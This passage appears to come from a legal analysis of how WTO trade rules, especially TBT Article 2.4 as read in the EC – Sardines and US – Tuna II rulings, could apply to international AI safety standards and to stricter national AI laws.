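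If a panel took a broader view and treated the subject as testing before release, the *EC – Sardines* rule on relevant parts would apply. A law that set the limit but omitted the recording and approval steps would leave out parts of the standard. The country could easily fix this by including those steps alongside its limit. A developer could then comply with both texts, so they would not contradict each other.

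The complainant could still argue that the law's practical effect comes entirely from the limit, so the standard is hardly the law's "principal constituent". The reference in *EC – Sardines* to a very strong and very close relationship supports the complainant, while the distinction in *EC – Hormones* between "based on" and "conform to" supports the country. No ruling, including *EC – Sardines*, settles which would prevail.

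Even if the complainant won that argument, it would still have to prove that the documented process is an effective and appropriate way to achieve the country's objective. Two developers could follow the process perfectly and have failure rates of 0.5 per cent and 20 per cent. It is hard to see how the complainant could show that such a process keeps failures to 1 per cent.

Suppose a clause in the standard expressly lets developers decide for themselves whether their test results are good enough for release. This is close to the "X sardines" clause. If a developer judged a 5 per cent failure rate acceptable, the standard would allow the system's release but the law would forbid it. A panel could find a contradiction without settling what "basis" means in general.

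A clause that only lets developers carry out their own tests would not contradict a numerical limit, because a developer could run the test itself and still have to meet the 1 per cent figure. The clause would conflict with a law that required an outside laboratory to do the testing, though that dispute might fall under the agreement's parallel rules on conformity assessment.

Even if a panel found a contradiction, the complainant would still need to prove that self-assessment achieves the country's objective, and the result could depend on how the panel describes that objective. If it is "keeping failures at or below 1 per cent", a standard that lets each developer choose its own limit looks ineffective, much as the Codex labelling standard did in *US – COOL*. If it is "protecting users from misuse", the complainant could offer evidence that developers who assess themselves protect users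 well enough, which is the sort of factual question on which Europe lost the sardines case.

WTO law lets each government choose its own level of protection, which supports the narrower description of a regulator's objective. In *EC – Sardines*, the Appellate Body compared Article 2.4 with the food safety agreement, which allows a government to seek more protection than a standard provides if it has assessed the risks properly. In the dolphin-safe labelling dispute, the panel measured an international standard against the level of protection that the United States had chosen. But the Appellate Body has never ruled under Article 2.4 on a regulator that demanded more safety than an international standard required.

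A plain numerical limit falls somewhere between a documented process and an express permission. If SC 42 wrote that failures "shall not exceed 5 per cent", a system that met a national limit of 1 per cent would also meet the standard. A complainant would answer that the standard implies permission to sell any system with a failure rate below 5 per cent. Drafters could avoid this argument by stating that countries may set stricter limits, but they would need to be explicit. The Codex clause on "X sardines" referred to "the law and custom of the country in which the product is sold", and that wording did not save the European rule.

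### Who gains from vague wording

The example changes the hypothesis in one important respect. A developer that wants to use trade law against strict rules needs a clear permission in the standard. It gains little by getting a clause watered down to "appropriate" testing, because vague text does little to restrain a strict government. A strict country can accept vague wording as a fallback, since the wording may be useless as a safety rule but leaves the country free to write its own.

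Article 2.4 could still contribute indirectly to vague standards. For example, a developer might propose a clause permitting self-assessment. Countries with strict laws might refuse it because it could be used against those laws, and propose a numerical limit, which the developer would refuse. The committee might then adopt "appropriate" because both sides can accept it. Signs of this would be objections to permissive clauses from countries with strict laws, as well as objections to demanding clauses from industry. A developer might also accept vague text simply to keep a strict limit out of countries that copy ISO/IEC standards without changing them, a motive unrelated to Article 2.4.

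### Criticism of the ruling

Horn and Weiler (2005) subtitled their commentary, *European Communities*, "Textualism and its Discontent". Textualism means resolving legal questions from the words of the treaty, as the Appellate Body did when it interpreted "basis". It relied on *Webster's* and the *Shorter Oxford*, and took the strength of a legal duty from a handful of near-synonyms. Dictionaries are poor guides to how much freedom governments meant to keep when they signed the agreement. A defender of the ruling can reply that the judges used more than dictionaries elsewhere in it, including the agreement's purpose when they dealt with existing laws, and that they declined to turn the definitions into a general test. That restraint limits the harm but leaves regulators without guidance.

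A more political objection is that the ruling turns voluntary standards into something close to law. Teaching materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2006) include a question about whether the case makes Codex standards "de facto binding" and whether this could backfire. If it does, it will probably be in the way this hypothesis describes, with governments bargaining harder over texts they used to treat as advice. The consensus holding strengthens the objection, since a country may have to use a standard it opposed. The EU had complained that only a few countries had approved the sardine standard, according to *WTO confirms illegal nature of EU norms for sardine trade names*, a trade-press report from Just Food.

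Since *EC – Sardines* was decided in 2002, Mexico has lost its Article 2.4 claims against the American meat labels and dolphin-safe labels, and Malaysia has lost its claim against the EU's biofuel rules. The complainant in *EC – Sardines* won on unusual facts. Codex had specifically permitted a practice, the European regulation banned exactly that practice, and the regulation's objective depended on a belief about consumers that the evidence did not support. An AI law would rarely match all three facts, unless SC 42 put an express permission into a standard and the country with the stricter law had little evidence that it was needed.

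## Which bodies can make an international standard: the Tuna–Dolphin case

A government can use Article 2.4 against a stricter foreign law only if the text it relies on is an international standard. In *EC – Sardines* both sides accepted that Codex writes such standards. There is more room for argument about AI, because ISO, the G7 governments and an American engineers' association have all published texts on how to develop it responsibly. In *US – Tuna II* (2012), the dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels, the Appellate Body explained how to tell which texts count as international standards.

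### The American label and the dolphin treaty

In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna and dolphins swim together, so a crew can catch tuna by chasing dolphins and closing a net around both. Fishers call this "setting on" dolphins, and the Mexican fleet relied on it. The United States refused the "dolphin-safe" label to all tuna caught this way. *The WTO Appellate Body Knocks Down U.S. "Dolphin-Safe" Tuna Labels* (Trujillo, 2012) lists further conditions for the label. For example, tuna from that region needed a certificate that the crew had killed or seriously injured no dolphins.

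Mexico pointed to a less strict definition, from the certification scheme of the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP). The AIDCP is a treaty from the late 1990s, mainly among countries that fish in the region, and the United States had also joined it. The scheme allows crews to set on dolphins as long as they don't kill or seriously injure any. Mexico argued that this definition was an international standard and that the United States should have used it as a basis for its own label.

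Sellers did not need the American label to sell tuna, but the Appellate Body still treated the labelling rules as a technical regulation, largely because they barred sellers from making any other claim about dolphin safety. Crowley and Howse (2014), in *Tuna–Dolphin II*, think this was a mistake because a government that only polices the truth of voluntary claims should not have to justify its rules as if it had made a label compulsory.

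The panel agreed with Mexico that the treaty's definition was a relevant international standard under Article 2.4 and that the United States had not used it. Mexico still lost the claim because it had not shown that the definition would achieve the American objectives at the level of protection the United States had chosen. According to Crowley and Howse, those objectives included sparing dolphins the stress and trauma of the chase, which a rule that covers only deaths and serious injuries can't do. A country with a strict AI law could make the same argument if it could name a harm that the international standard doesn't address. The finding against Mexico has only a panel's authority, though, because the Appellate Body decided the claim on another ground and did not review it.

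### The test for an international standardizing body

The TBT Agreement defines a "standard" and an "international body" but not an "international standard". The WTO Appellate Body built a definition from those two terms and from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a 1991 glossary whose definitions the agreement adopts unless its own differ. An international standard must be approved by an international standardizing body, which must have "recognized activities in standardization" and be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. The definition does not seem to restrict the subject of the standard.

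Parts of this test are easy to pass. The panel looked for an "organization", which under the glossary needs a constitution and its own administration. The Appellate Body corrected this, because the agreement refers to a "body", which can be a looser arrangement. Making standards does not have to be the body's main work. The United States argued that the plural "activities" implied more than one standard, but the judges thought a single standard could be enough. The food safety agreement names particular standards organisations and the TBT Agreement does not, which suggested to the judges that the negotiators wanted to encourage new bodies as well as established ones.

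Recognition is harder to establish. At a minimum, WTO members must know, or have reason to expect, that the body is writing standards. A panel also looks for signs that governments and national standards bodies accept the work as valid, for example by taking part in it or using the results. The participants' approval may not be enough, because Article 2.4 also binds countries that did not take part, but recognition is easier to show when more countries participate. The standard does not have to be in wide use.

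Mexico's argument failed because the Appellate Body found that the treaty was not open enough to new parties. The panel had found that any country whose vessels fished in the area could sign from May 1998 to May 1999, and that no rule stopped any country from fishing there. Since then, countries could join if the existing parties invited them. The Appellate Body held that a body must be open "at every stage of standards development", so a past signing period is not enough, and that joining by invitation meets this requirement only if countries that express interest are invited automatically.

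The treaty's parties decided on each invitation by consensus, so any of them could block a newcomer. Mexico called the invitation a formality and said no other country had asked to join. But it could not show that a country that asked would automatically be invited. At the hearing, the United States pointed out that Mexico had struggled to join another fisheries body. The Appellate Body therefore reversed the finding that the treaty's definition was an international standard. The United States still won the Article 2.4 claim, now because there was no such standard for it to use.

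Trujillo partly attributes the ruling to the treaty's small membership, but the Appellate Body relied on the rules for joining. A group of ten countries could pass the openness test if any WTO member could join on request.

The requirement that a body be open to all WTO members is demanding, because many international organisations choose their members. Pauwelyn (2012), in *Tuna*, remarks that the WTO itself would fail, since its existing members decide by consensus whether to admit a new one. That isn't quite right, because the test is only whether WTO members can join, and they all belong already. But the remark does show how unusual it is for an intergovernmental body to admit everyone who asks.

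### The 2000 decision and its six principles

To interpret "open" and "recognized", the Appellate Body used a decision that the TBT Committee had adopted in 2000. The decision sets out six principles for making international standards:

1. **Transparency.** Interested parties in all WTO members should have easy access to drafts and final texts.
2. **Openness.** Bodies from all WTO members should be able to take part, without discrimination, at every stage.
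3. **Impartiality and consensus.** Everyone should have a meaningful chance to contribute, and the process should not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions.
4. **Effectiveness and relevance.** Standards should meet real regulatory and market needs, should not distort the global market, and should specify performance where possible.
5. **Coherence.** Standards bodies should cooperate and avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work.
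6. **The development dimension.** Developing countries should be able to take part effectively.

The panel in *EC – Sardines* had called the decision a "policy statement of preference". The Appellate Body gave it more weight in *US – Tuna II*, treating it as a "subsequent agreement" between the parties about how to interpret or apply the treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires judges to take such agreements into account when interpreting a treaty. The Appellate Body reasoned that the decision came after the TBT Agreement, that it was adopted by consensus in a committee on which every WTO member sits, and that its purpose was to clarify what an international standard is. Its weight in a given case depends on how specifically it bears on the term in dispute.

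Scholars disagree about how much this changed. Crowley and Howse think the Appellate Body turned soft guidance into a code of procedure for standards bodies, and that a panel must now check the six principles whenever a government relies on an international standard. They criticise Wijkström and McDaniels for playing this down. The ruling is worded more cautiously than Crowley and Howse suggest. The judges said that evidence of following the principles would be relevant and would make recognition "easier" to find. The Appellate Body did not adopt the stricter rule Japan had asked for, under which no standard would count if its makers had disregarded the principles.

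It is unclear whether an international standard must be adopted by consensus. In *EC – Sardines* the Appellate Body held that a standard can trigger the duty in Article 2.4 without consensus. In *US – Tuna II* it said that an international standard might have to meet further procedural conditions, but left open whether consensus was one of them, because the American appeal concerned only the type of body. It did not explain how this fits with the earlier ruling. Consensus is also part of the third of the six principles, so it now counts as evidence that governments recognise a body's work. If a body adopts a standard by a narrow majority, there is therefore some risk that a panel will not accept the standard.

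This somewhat supports the hypothesis, because a cautious body that wants its standards to have legal weight has a reason to keep its consensus rules. How much power objectors have in practice depends on the ISO and IEC voting rules.

### Applying the test to AI bodies

ISO and IEC should easily qualify as international standardizing bodies. Each is open to a national body from every country, and SC 42's wide membership makes recognition easy to show. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) describes SC 42 as the most active and well-established body in international AI standard-setting.

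A government that wanted to escape an SC 42 standard could still make a few arguments. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, while the transparency principle calls for easy access to the final text. Glinski (2014), in *Competing Transnational Regimes under WTO Law*, reports long-standing criticism that industry dominates ISO, and that interests which lose out in a national standards body have no voice at the international level. The Appellate Body said that a standardizing body must not privilege particular interests. But these complaints concern how the process works in practice, and ISO's formal rules would be a strong answer to them. An argument from a literal reading of "at least all Members" would be harder to answer, because Taiwan is a WTO member, and was a third party in the tuna case, but belongs to neither ISO nor ITU. Even so, a panel seems very unlikely to disqualify either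 organisation for that reason.

ITU raises a further difficulty because it is a UN agency whose full members are states. Crowley and Howse point out that the treaty refers to openness to the "relevant bodies" of WTO members, which may be private standards organisations, and that such organisations usually can't join an intergovernmental body. A strict reading could exclude the standards work of the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization. They suggest it might be enough if each WTO member could join and include its standards experts in its delegation, but admit this would not help WTO members that are not states, such as Hong Kong. A panel would probably accept ITU, since governments have used its telecommunications standards for generations.

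The sharpest disagreement concerns the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional association that also writes AI standards. Individuals and organisations join it directly, not as representatives of countries. Glinski describes an old dispute between the EU and the United States over bodies like this. The EU held that only a body with delegations from all countries could produce a genuine international consensus, since national bodies have to put the standards into effect. The United States argued that what mattered was a fair, open procedure that drew on technical expertise from anywhere. Each side had a commercial interest in its position, because European countries have many votes in ISO while American private organisations write standards that companies use around the world.

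The 2000 decision mentions both national bodies and a fair procedure, so it did not settle the dispute. Weiss (2016), writing for ASTM, an American standards organisation with a clear interest in the answer, reads it as making the process decisive, whatever the body is called. *US – Tuna II* partly supports this reading, because the judges examined how the treaty worked instead of looking for approved names. But they also kept the phrase "relevant bodies" of all WTO members, and treated participation by governments and national standards bodies as evidence of recognition. IEEE could argue that any national standards body can join it as an organisation, but no WTO ruling has decided whether that is enough.

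The answer matters to the hypothesis because it affects how much competition SC 42 faces. If IEEE standards count, a government could find two international standards on the same subject, and Wijkström and McDaniels note that the agreement leaves governments some flexibility over which to use. Weakening the SC 42 text would then achieve less, since a country that wanted strict rules could base its law on a stricter IEEE text. If only bodies with national delegations count, SC 42 has few rivals and disputes over its drafts matter more.

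CEN and CENELEC cannot make international standards because they are regional bodies. A text from their joint AI committee, JTC 21, can therefore benefit from trade law's preference for international standards only if ISO or IEC also adopts it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its AI principles in 2019. Its existing members decide whom to admit, much as the dolphin treaty's parties did. Countries outside the OECD can sign up to the principles, as Egypt has, but signing a finished text is not the same as taking part at every stage. The G7, which published the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, is even more closed because it has no procedure for countries to apply to join. Both texts are also so general that a panel might doubt whether they are standards, as the Australian tobacco panel did with the guidelines on plain packaging.

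The international network of government AI institutes is perhaps the most interesting case, because its members test advanced AI systems themselves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists institutes or similar bodies in the UK, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Ten members founded the network in November 2024. The network could easily pass some parts of the test, since a body need not be a formal organisation or have written more than one standard. But it fails on openness as long as existing members decide who joins.

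The network's members could change that by admitting an institute from any WTO member on request. If they don't, a government could still cite the network's testing methods as evidence for its own law, as Australia did with the tobacco guidelines.

### Small expert groups and stricter text

*US – Tuna II* gives a legal advantage to open bodies over small expert groups, but this may not weaken AI safety standards. The Appellate Body did not require a body to be slow, large or long established, and it has not yet required consensus. A few countries that wanted strict AI testing could create a new body, admit any WTO member that asked, and adopt standards by majority vote. Countries with laxer views could then join and, if there were enough of them, outvote the founders. The new body would also have to show that WTO members recognised its work, which would be difficult if few of them took part.

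Small groups do not always write stricter standards either. A small group wrote the dolphin treaty, and its definition was weaker than the American one. Glinski observes that an agreement among fishing nations did not ensure that anyone would represent consumers or conservation, and reports that environmental groups call the treaty's label a "death certificate" for dolphins. If the panel's view had stood, such a group could have written a lenient standard and cited it against every other country's law. A handful of countries with large AI industries could try the same with a lenient testing standard, but the openness requirement is an obstacle.

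Earth Island Institute, an American environmental organisation, worked with three big American tuna companies to develop strict dolphin-safe criteria, which did not allow setting nets on dolphins. According to Glinski, more than 300 companies from over 50 countries had since adopted the criteria, making up more than 90 per cent of the world's tuna companies. Much of the pressure to adopt them came from American law and shoppers, but companies selling in other markets adopted them too. The United States never argued that the criteria were an international standard, and Glinski suggests that it may have feared setting a precedent for other campaigners' standards.

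She proposes a way to give such texts legal value. When a government follows a standard under Article 2.5, the effects fall mainly on businesses, so broad agreement among the businesses concerned should be enough for the standard to count. Under Article 2.4, a standard can limit a government's power to protect the public, so its makers should also have to represent the public interest.

This would suit AI safety, because a demanding test that the leading developers had agreed on could help to defend governments that adopted it without restraining governments that wanted to require more. But the agreement uses the same words, "relevant international standards", in both articles, and the Appellate Body cited the obligations and the privileges together when it explained why standards bodies must be open. A panel would probably read the phrase the same way in both articles.

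The best argument for the openness requirement is legitimacy. Article 2.4 can require a country to base its laws on a standard, and it would be unfair to do so with a standard the country had no chance to influence. The EU told the Appellate Body that recognition gives standards the legitimacy needed for their "potentially far-reaching effects". Pauwelyn calls the standard-setters' benchmark "thick stakeholder consensus" and considers it in many respects more demanding than ordinary treaty-making, which needs only the "thin" consent of states. In 2000 the TBT Committee also thought that open and impartial bodies were more likely to produce standards that work around the world. In AI, a few rich countries writing a standard could easily overlook failures that appear only in languages their experts don't speak.

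Legitimacy is a reason to accept a standard, but a legitimate standard isn't necessarily strict, because a committee can represent everyone fairly and still agree on very little. Opening a body to all countries also doesn't guarantee that the people a standard is meant to protect will be heard, because they depend on their national delegations to speak for them.

If the legal premium were the main cause of weak text, texts without it should tend to be more demanding. The OECD principles and the Hiroshima code lack the premium but are no more demanding. Under the code's first action, developers are to take "appropriate measures" to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks. Scholefield and colleagues note that many international AI initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. This is some evidence against the hypothesis, though the comparison is rough because governments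 wrote these texts as political statements, not technical specifications.

Testing methods from the institutes would make a better comparison with SC 42's standards. Even in that comparison, weak text might reflect the state of the science. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute as saying in 2024 that evaluations could not yet be used to certify a system as safe.

The ruling could also change how governments cooperate. Crowley and Howse ask whether standards bodies will reform their procedures so that their standards qualify as international, and add that some governments might prefer to keep a body from qualifying. Countries with strict AI laws have a reason to keep the network of institutes from qualifying. If the network stays closed, its members can agree on a common minimum for testing without worrying that another government will use that minimum under Article 2.4 against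 a member that demands more.

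## Whether the rule reaches AI laws, and how it is enforced

The duty in Article 2.4 applies only to rules about products, and it restrains a government only if another government can enforce it. Many AI laws regulate something closer to a service, and the WTO has had no working appeal court for seven years. The legal advantage of being an international standard may therefore be much smaller for AI than one would expect from the rulings on sardines and tuna.

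### Scanners, chatbots and downloads

The TBT Agreement covers industrial and agricultural products, while services fall under a separate WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Sekine (2024), who studied how the EU's AI Act fits with trade law, thinks trade in AI can fall under either agreement, depending on how the AI reaches its user.

An imported hospital scanner with built-in AI that looks for tumours is a tangible good, and Sekine sees no controversy about applying the goods rules to it. WTO members already treat such products this way. The WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2024), a list for the TBT Committee's March 2024 meeting, includes a complaint by China and Japan about the EU's medical device rules that members had raised 14 times before. *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* (2021), a book chapter on connected technology, reports a growing number of notifications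 of draft rules on drones and self-driving cars. Some governments notified rules on 3D printers because people might use them to make weapons. A rule that an AI system must resist misuse can therefore fall under the agreement even though the danger comes from the user.

A chatbot is different because the user receives nothing to keep or resell except the answer. When a user in Nairobi types a question into a browser, a computer in another country runs the model and sends back the answer. Sekine would apply GATS when AI supplies information as a standalone service. Similarly, in a 2005 dispute over American laws against online gambling, the WTO Appellate Body treated bets that Americans placed with websites in Antigua as cross-border trade in services.

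Downloadable model weights are the hard case. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the file can run the model on their own computers. If the developer mailed the file on a hard drive, a physical good would cross the border, but WTO members do not agree on what crosses when the file is sent over the internet. Sekine borrows the term "e-products" for things that can be delivered physically or online, such as music on a CD or as a download.

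Some argue that the download is a good because the customer gets a lasting copy and needs no further help from the developer, and because the law should not depend on the method of delivery. Others argue that it is a service because nothing physical moves and customs schedules have no category for it. The EU has long held that anything delivered electronically is a service. The United States has been more open to applying the goods rules, which generally liberalize trade more.

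Sekine finds no clear answer, and the WTO is unlikely to supply one soon. A group of members has finished an agreement on electronic commerce. According to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026), adding it to the WTO's rules requires consensus, and opponents of such partial agreements, mainly India, have blocked it. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, also doubts whether the agreement clearly applies to AI.

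The same function can also be supplied as either a good or a service. Sekine's example is car navigation, which a driver can buy as a dedicated device or use through a phone app. Similarly, the hospital's scanner might send its images to a server abroad for analysis, and a rule on the accuracy of that analysis would then look like a rule on a service.

Companies offer most of the strongest AI models over the internet and keep the weights to themselves, so the TBT Agreement is least likely to cover the systems that worry safety regulators most. It applies much more clearly to medical devices, vehicles, robots and toys.

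However, a general AI law can fall under the TBT Agreement even if it also covers services. The EU's AI Act applies to both scanners and chatbots, and WTO judges have accepted since a 1997 dispute over bananas that one measure can fall under both the goods rules and the services rules. A panel could therefore examine the Act under the agreement to the extent that it regulates goods. A legislature that wants one set of rules for all AI might adjust the whole law to satisfy the rules for goods.

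### The weaker wording for services

GATS has no equivalent of Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement. However, Article VI:5(b) requires adjudicators to take account of "international standards of relevant international organizations applied by that Member" when they judge certain licensing requirements, qualification requirements and technical standards. A footnote defines the relevant organisations by the same openness test as the TBT Agreement, so ISO and IEC should qualify.

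The provision covers only international standards "applied by that Member". A government that follows an ISO/IEC standard can therefore cite it in its own defence, but the provition gives a complainant no claim against a government that ignores the standard. Even when a government follows the standard, it is only taken into account, which is weaker than a presumption.

Article VI:5(b) is also part of a narrow obligation, which applies only in service sectors that the government has promised to open to foreign suppliers. The complainant must show that the rule undermines that promise, that it is unclear, biased or more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service, and that nobody could reasonably have expected it when the government made the promise. Most governments made their promises in the 1990s, so a complainant could argue that nobody foresaw tests for chatbots. A regulator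 could answer that everyone expects governments to regulate risky new technology.

A 2021 paper on the domestic regulation of services, which some seventy WTO members adopted, adds little. It commits governments to encourage their regulators to choose technical standards developed through open and transparent processes, but it does not require the use of international standards.

GATS poses a greater legal risk to outright bans. In the gambling case, the Appellate Body treated a complete ban on remote supply as a quota of zero, which breaks a market access commitment unless an exception applies. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, finds that these bans could conflict with both agreements. But a market access claim doesn't depend on international standards, so it gives no one a reason to contest SC 42's drafts.

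### Rules for products and rules for companies

A law on AI in physical goods still has to be a technical regulation before Article 2.4 applies. According to Azevedo, the Appellate Body uses a three-part test:

1. The measure applies to an identifiable product or group of products.
2. It lays down product characteristics.
3. Compliance with those characteristics is mandatory.

The second part is difficult to apply to AI laws. A rule that a scanner must detect 95 per cent of tumours clearly sets a product characteristic, but it is less clear that a rule requiring the manufacturer to appoint a safety officer does. The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. Sekine observes that it mostly requires companies to build and run their own risk management systems, without setting a fixed threshold of protection. Under the Act, a company's quality system must also include record-keeping, resource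 management and the responsibilities of managers.

The definition also covers processes and production methods that are "related" to product characteristics. In *EC – Seal Products* (2014), a dispute over the EU's ban on seal fur and meat, the Appellate Body required a sufficient connection between the method and the characteristics. It held that the EU's rules, which depended on who had hunted the seal and why, did not set product characteristics. It declined to decide whether they set out related production methods, because the question raised "important systemic issues".

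The panel in the palm oil dispute was more generous to complainants. It accepted that whether a biofuel counts as "renewable" can be a product characteristic, even though the answer depends on how a farmer grew the crop rather than on the fuel itself. Azevedo asks whether "safe" could likewise be a characteristic of an AI system. If so, the many duties that make a system legally safe would together form a technical regulation. That seems plausible for duties about testing and training data, which affect how the system behaves, but less so for duties about how a company reports to its board.

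The standards themselves raise a similar difficulty. The TBT Agreement defines a standard as a document that provides rules or guidelines for products or related production methods, but ISO/IEC 42001 addresses organisations. A bank that only uses AI made by others can be certified under it, and two certified developers can sell systems with very different failure rates. A government that wants to avoid following the standard could argue that it is too loosely connected to any product.

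The opposing argument is that building an AI system is a production process, and a standard that governs how a company designs, tests and monitors its systems surely affects what those systems do. The definition also includes "guidelines", a loose word. A panel would probably accept some clauses as relevant and not others, since Article 2.4 refers to "the relevant parts" of standards. No WTO ruling settles the point. Vocabulary standards more clearly qualify, because the treaty allows a standard to deal exclusively with terminology as it applies to a product.

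Management-system standards could still matter through the rules on conformity assessment. Azevedo reports that the palm oil panel read "procedure" broadly enough to include certification and auditing. If a country required audits as proof that AI products complied with its law, it would have to consider international guides for auditors, which might include ISO/IEC 42006.

ISO/IEC 42001 fits more easily into the services agreement than into the TBT Agreement, because the services agreement does not tie "international standards" to products. But the services agreement gives the standard less legal force.

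### AI laws in the TBT Committee

Governments have acted while these legal questions remain unsettled. The EU's notification of its draft AI Act, dated 11 November 2021, listed the objectives as prevention of deceptive practices and consumer protection, protection of health and safety, quality requirements, and harmonisation. The notification mentioned fundamental rights, which the Article 2.5 presumption does not cover, but did not list them as an objective.

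Members state on the notification form which products a measure covers, and their answers show how uncertain they are about classifying AI. The EU used an international code for information technology. Kenya notified a code of practice for AI applications under the customs heading for electrical machinery, which covers physical goods. Azevedo concludes that members do not decide whether AI is a good or a service before they notify. Notification is weak evidence that the rule covers a measure, because governments face no criticism for being too transparent.

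Azevedo estimates that by July 2024 members had notified around 500 measures on digital products and raised 51 specific trade concerns about them. These are rough figures from a manual sort of 3,676 search results, and they include drones, 5G equipment and medical software as well as AI. Far fewer dealt with AI laws in particular.

Azevedo describes one dispute over a general AI law, between China and the EU. In March 2022 China complained that the Act's definition of an AI system was too broad and asked the EU to drop market surveillance authorities' power to see source code. China raised the matter again in November 2022 and at meetings in 2023, and also objected to the conformity assessment rules and the size of the fines. The EU replied that authorities needed access to source code to check high-risk systems and would get it only on a reasoned request. It said the fines were modelled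 on existing laws such as its data protection regulation.

In Azevedo's account, neither government cited an ISO or IEC standard. The EU came closest, saying it had taken account of the OECD's internationally recognised definition of an AI system. But the OECD chooses its own members, so after *US – Tuna II* its definition would probably not count as an international standard. SC 42's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, would have a much better claim to be one. It appeared in mid-2022, between China's first and second interventions, but would have been little use to China because it also defines an AI system broadly. One dispute proves little, but this is the most direct test so far of whether governments use SC 42's texts against an AI law, and it offers no sign that they do.

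By March 2024 the AI Act had dropped off the committee's agenda. None of the 70 concerns the WTO listed for that month's meeting has AI in its title. China's attention had apparently moved to cybersecurity. It first challenged an EU proposal on the security of connected products in June 2023, as the WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023) records, and in March 2024 it also complained about an EU security certification scheme. Feng (2026), in *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*, reports that China took another EU security proposal to the WTO in May 2026. These measures can shut Chinese suppliers out of a market, which may explain why they drew more sustained opposition than a law on AI risk.

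The committee discussed 79 trade concerns at its 100th meeting, on 10–13 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). Speakers at a session on standards stressed the six principles and the use of international standards in regulation, and other sessions dealt with digital data and 3D printing. A government that wanted to question an AI law could easily do so in the committee.

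The effect of such questions is harder to judge. Azevedo calls the committee's AI discussions superficial and notes that governments settle many concerns bilaterally without publishing the result. In another WTO body, the Council for Trade in Goods, members had reported 35 per cent of the 241 concerns raised between 1995 and May 2026 as fully or partly resolved, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). If the TBT Committee does about as well, a complaint there has some effect, but a determined regulator can usually keep its rule despite it.

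### Panels without an appeal court

When talks fail, a government can still ask for a panel. Under WTO rules, members adopt a panel's report almost automatically unless one side appeals, and an appeal suspends adoption until the Appellate Body has finished. The United States, which accused the Appellate Body's judges of exceeding their powers, has blocked new appointments since 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a new case. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and keep the report from being adopted. The ruling then has no binding force, and the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate with tariffs.

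Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void", and governments of all kinds have done it. Even the EU, a strong defender of the appeal system, did so in 2020 after a panel ruled partly against it in a case Russia brought over anti-dumping duties.

In April 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and other WTO members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agree in advance not to appeal disputes with one another to the non-functioning Appellate Body. Instead, the losing party can ask three arbitrators from a standing list of ten to review the panel's legal findings. The review normally takes no more than 90 days, and the result is binding. The arrangement replaces only the appeal stage, and only between its members. Japan, the United Kingdom and Malaysia have since joined, but the United States and India have not.

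China and the EU are both members, so China could challenge the AI Act before a panel and, after any appeal, get a binding result. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, could win a case against the EU or South Korea, but the losing side could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions. The United States has thus largely given up its ability to enforce Article 2.4 for its own companies, which have the most to gain from it.

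Even so, litigation remains a real threat. Losing governments sometimes accept a panel's report. Neither side appealed in the palm oil case, and WTO members adopted that report in April 2024, even though Malaysia had not yet joined the interim arrangement. Since 2021, the EU has also had the power to retaliate against governments that block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear cases.

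Governments also rarely enforced the agreement through litigation. Azevedo counts 11 TBT disputes up to mid-2024, compared with more than 53,000 notifications and 828 specific trade concerns. Governments mostly followed the agreement, or argued about it in committee, without bringing a case. Some of them presumably did so because they knew a case was possible. But habit, the wish for reciprocal treatment and officials who take legal duties seriously must also explain much of this behaviour, and these remain despite the loss of the appeal court.

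### Standards clauses in newer trade agreements

Many trade agreements outside the WTO repeat the preference for international standards, and some make it more specific. The agreement between the EU and Japan, in force since 2019, names ISO, IEC, ITU and Codex among the bodies whose standards are relevant international standards, provided the bodies followed the six principles. Between those two parties, that removes most of the doubt about whether SC 42's standards qualify.

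The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, adopts the American position in the old argument over whether bodies like IEEE can set international standards. Its parties must use only the TBT Committee's 2000 decision to identify international standards, and may not consider where a body is based, whether it is governmental, or whether it limits participation to national delegations. In North America, an IEEE standard can therefore qualify as an international standard on the same terms as an SC 42 standard.

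The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, also adopts the 2000 decision. But a complaint that rests only on the TBT provisions the CPTPP copies must go to the WTO instead of the CPTPP's own tribunals, so copying those provisions does not make them easier to enforce.

Clauses on AI itself are softer, and most promise cooperation on frameworks for trustworthy AI. Azevedo found such clauses in five agreements as of October 2024, four of them digital economy agreements that Singapore had signed with partners such as Australia, Chile and the United Kingdom. The clause in the agreement between the United Kingdom and Singapore goes furthest, covering technical standards, algorithmic transparency and joint testing, but it is still mainly about cooperation.

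The reciprocal trade deals that the United States negotiated in 2025 and 2026 depart from this pattern. In a joint statement of November 2025, Argentina agreed to admit American goods that meet "applicable U.S. or international standards" without additional conformity assessment. Malaysia had accepted similar terms the month before. Indonesia, which signed its agreement in February 2026, had already promised to accept American approvals for medical devices. The United States did not promise in return to admit goods that meet Argentine or Malaysian standards.

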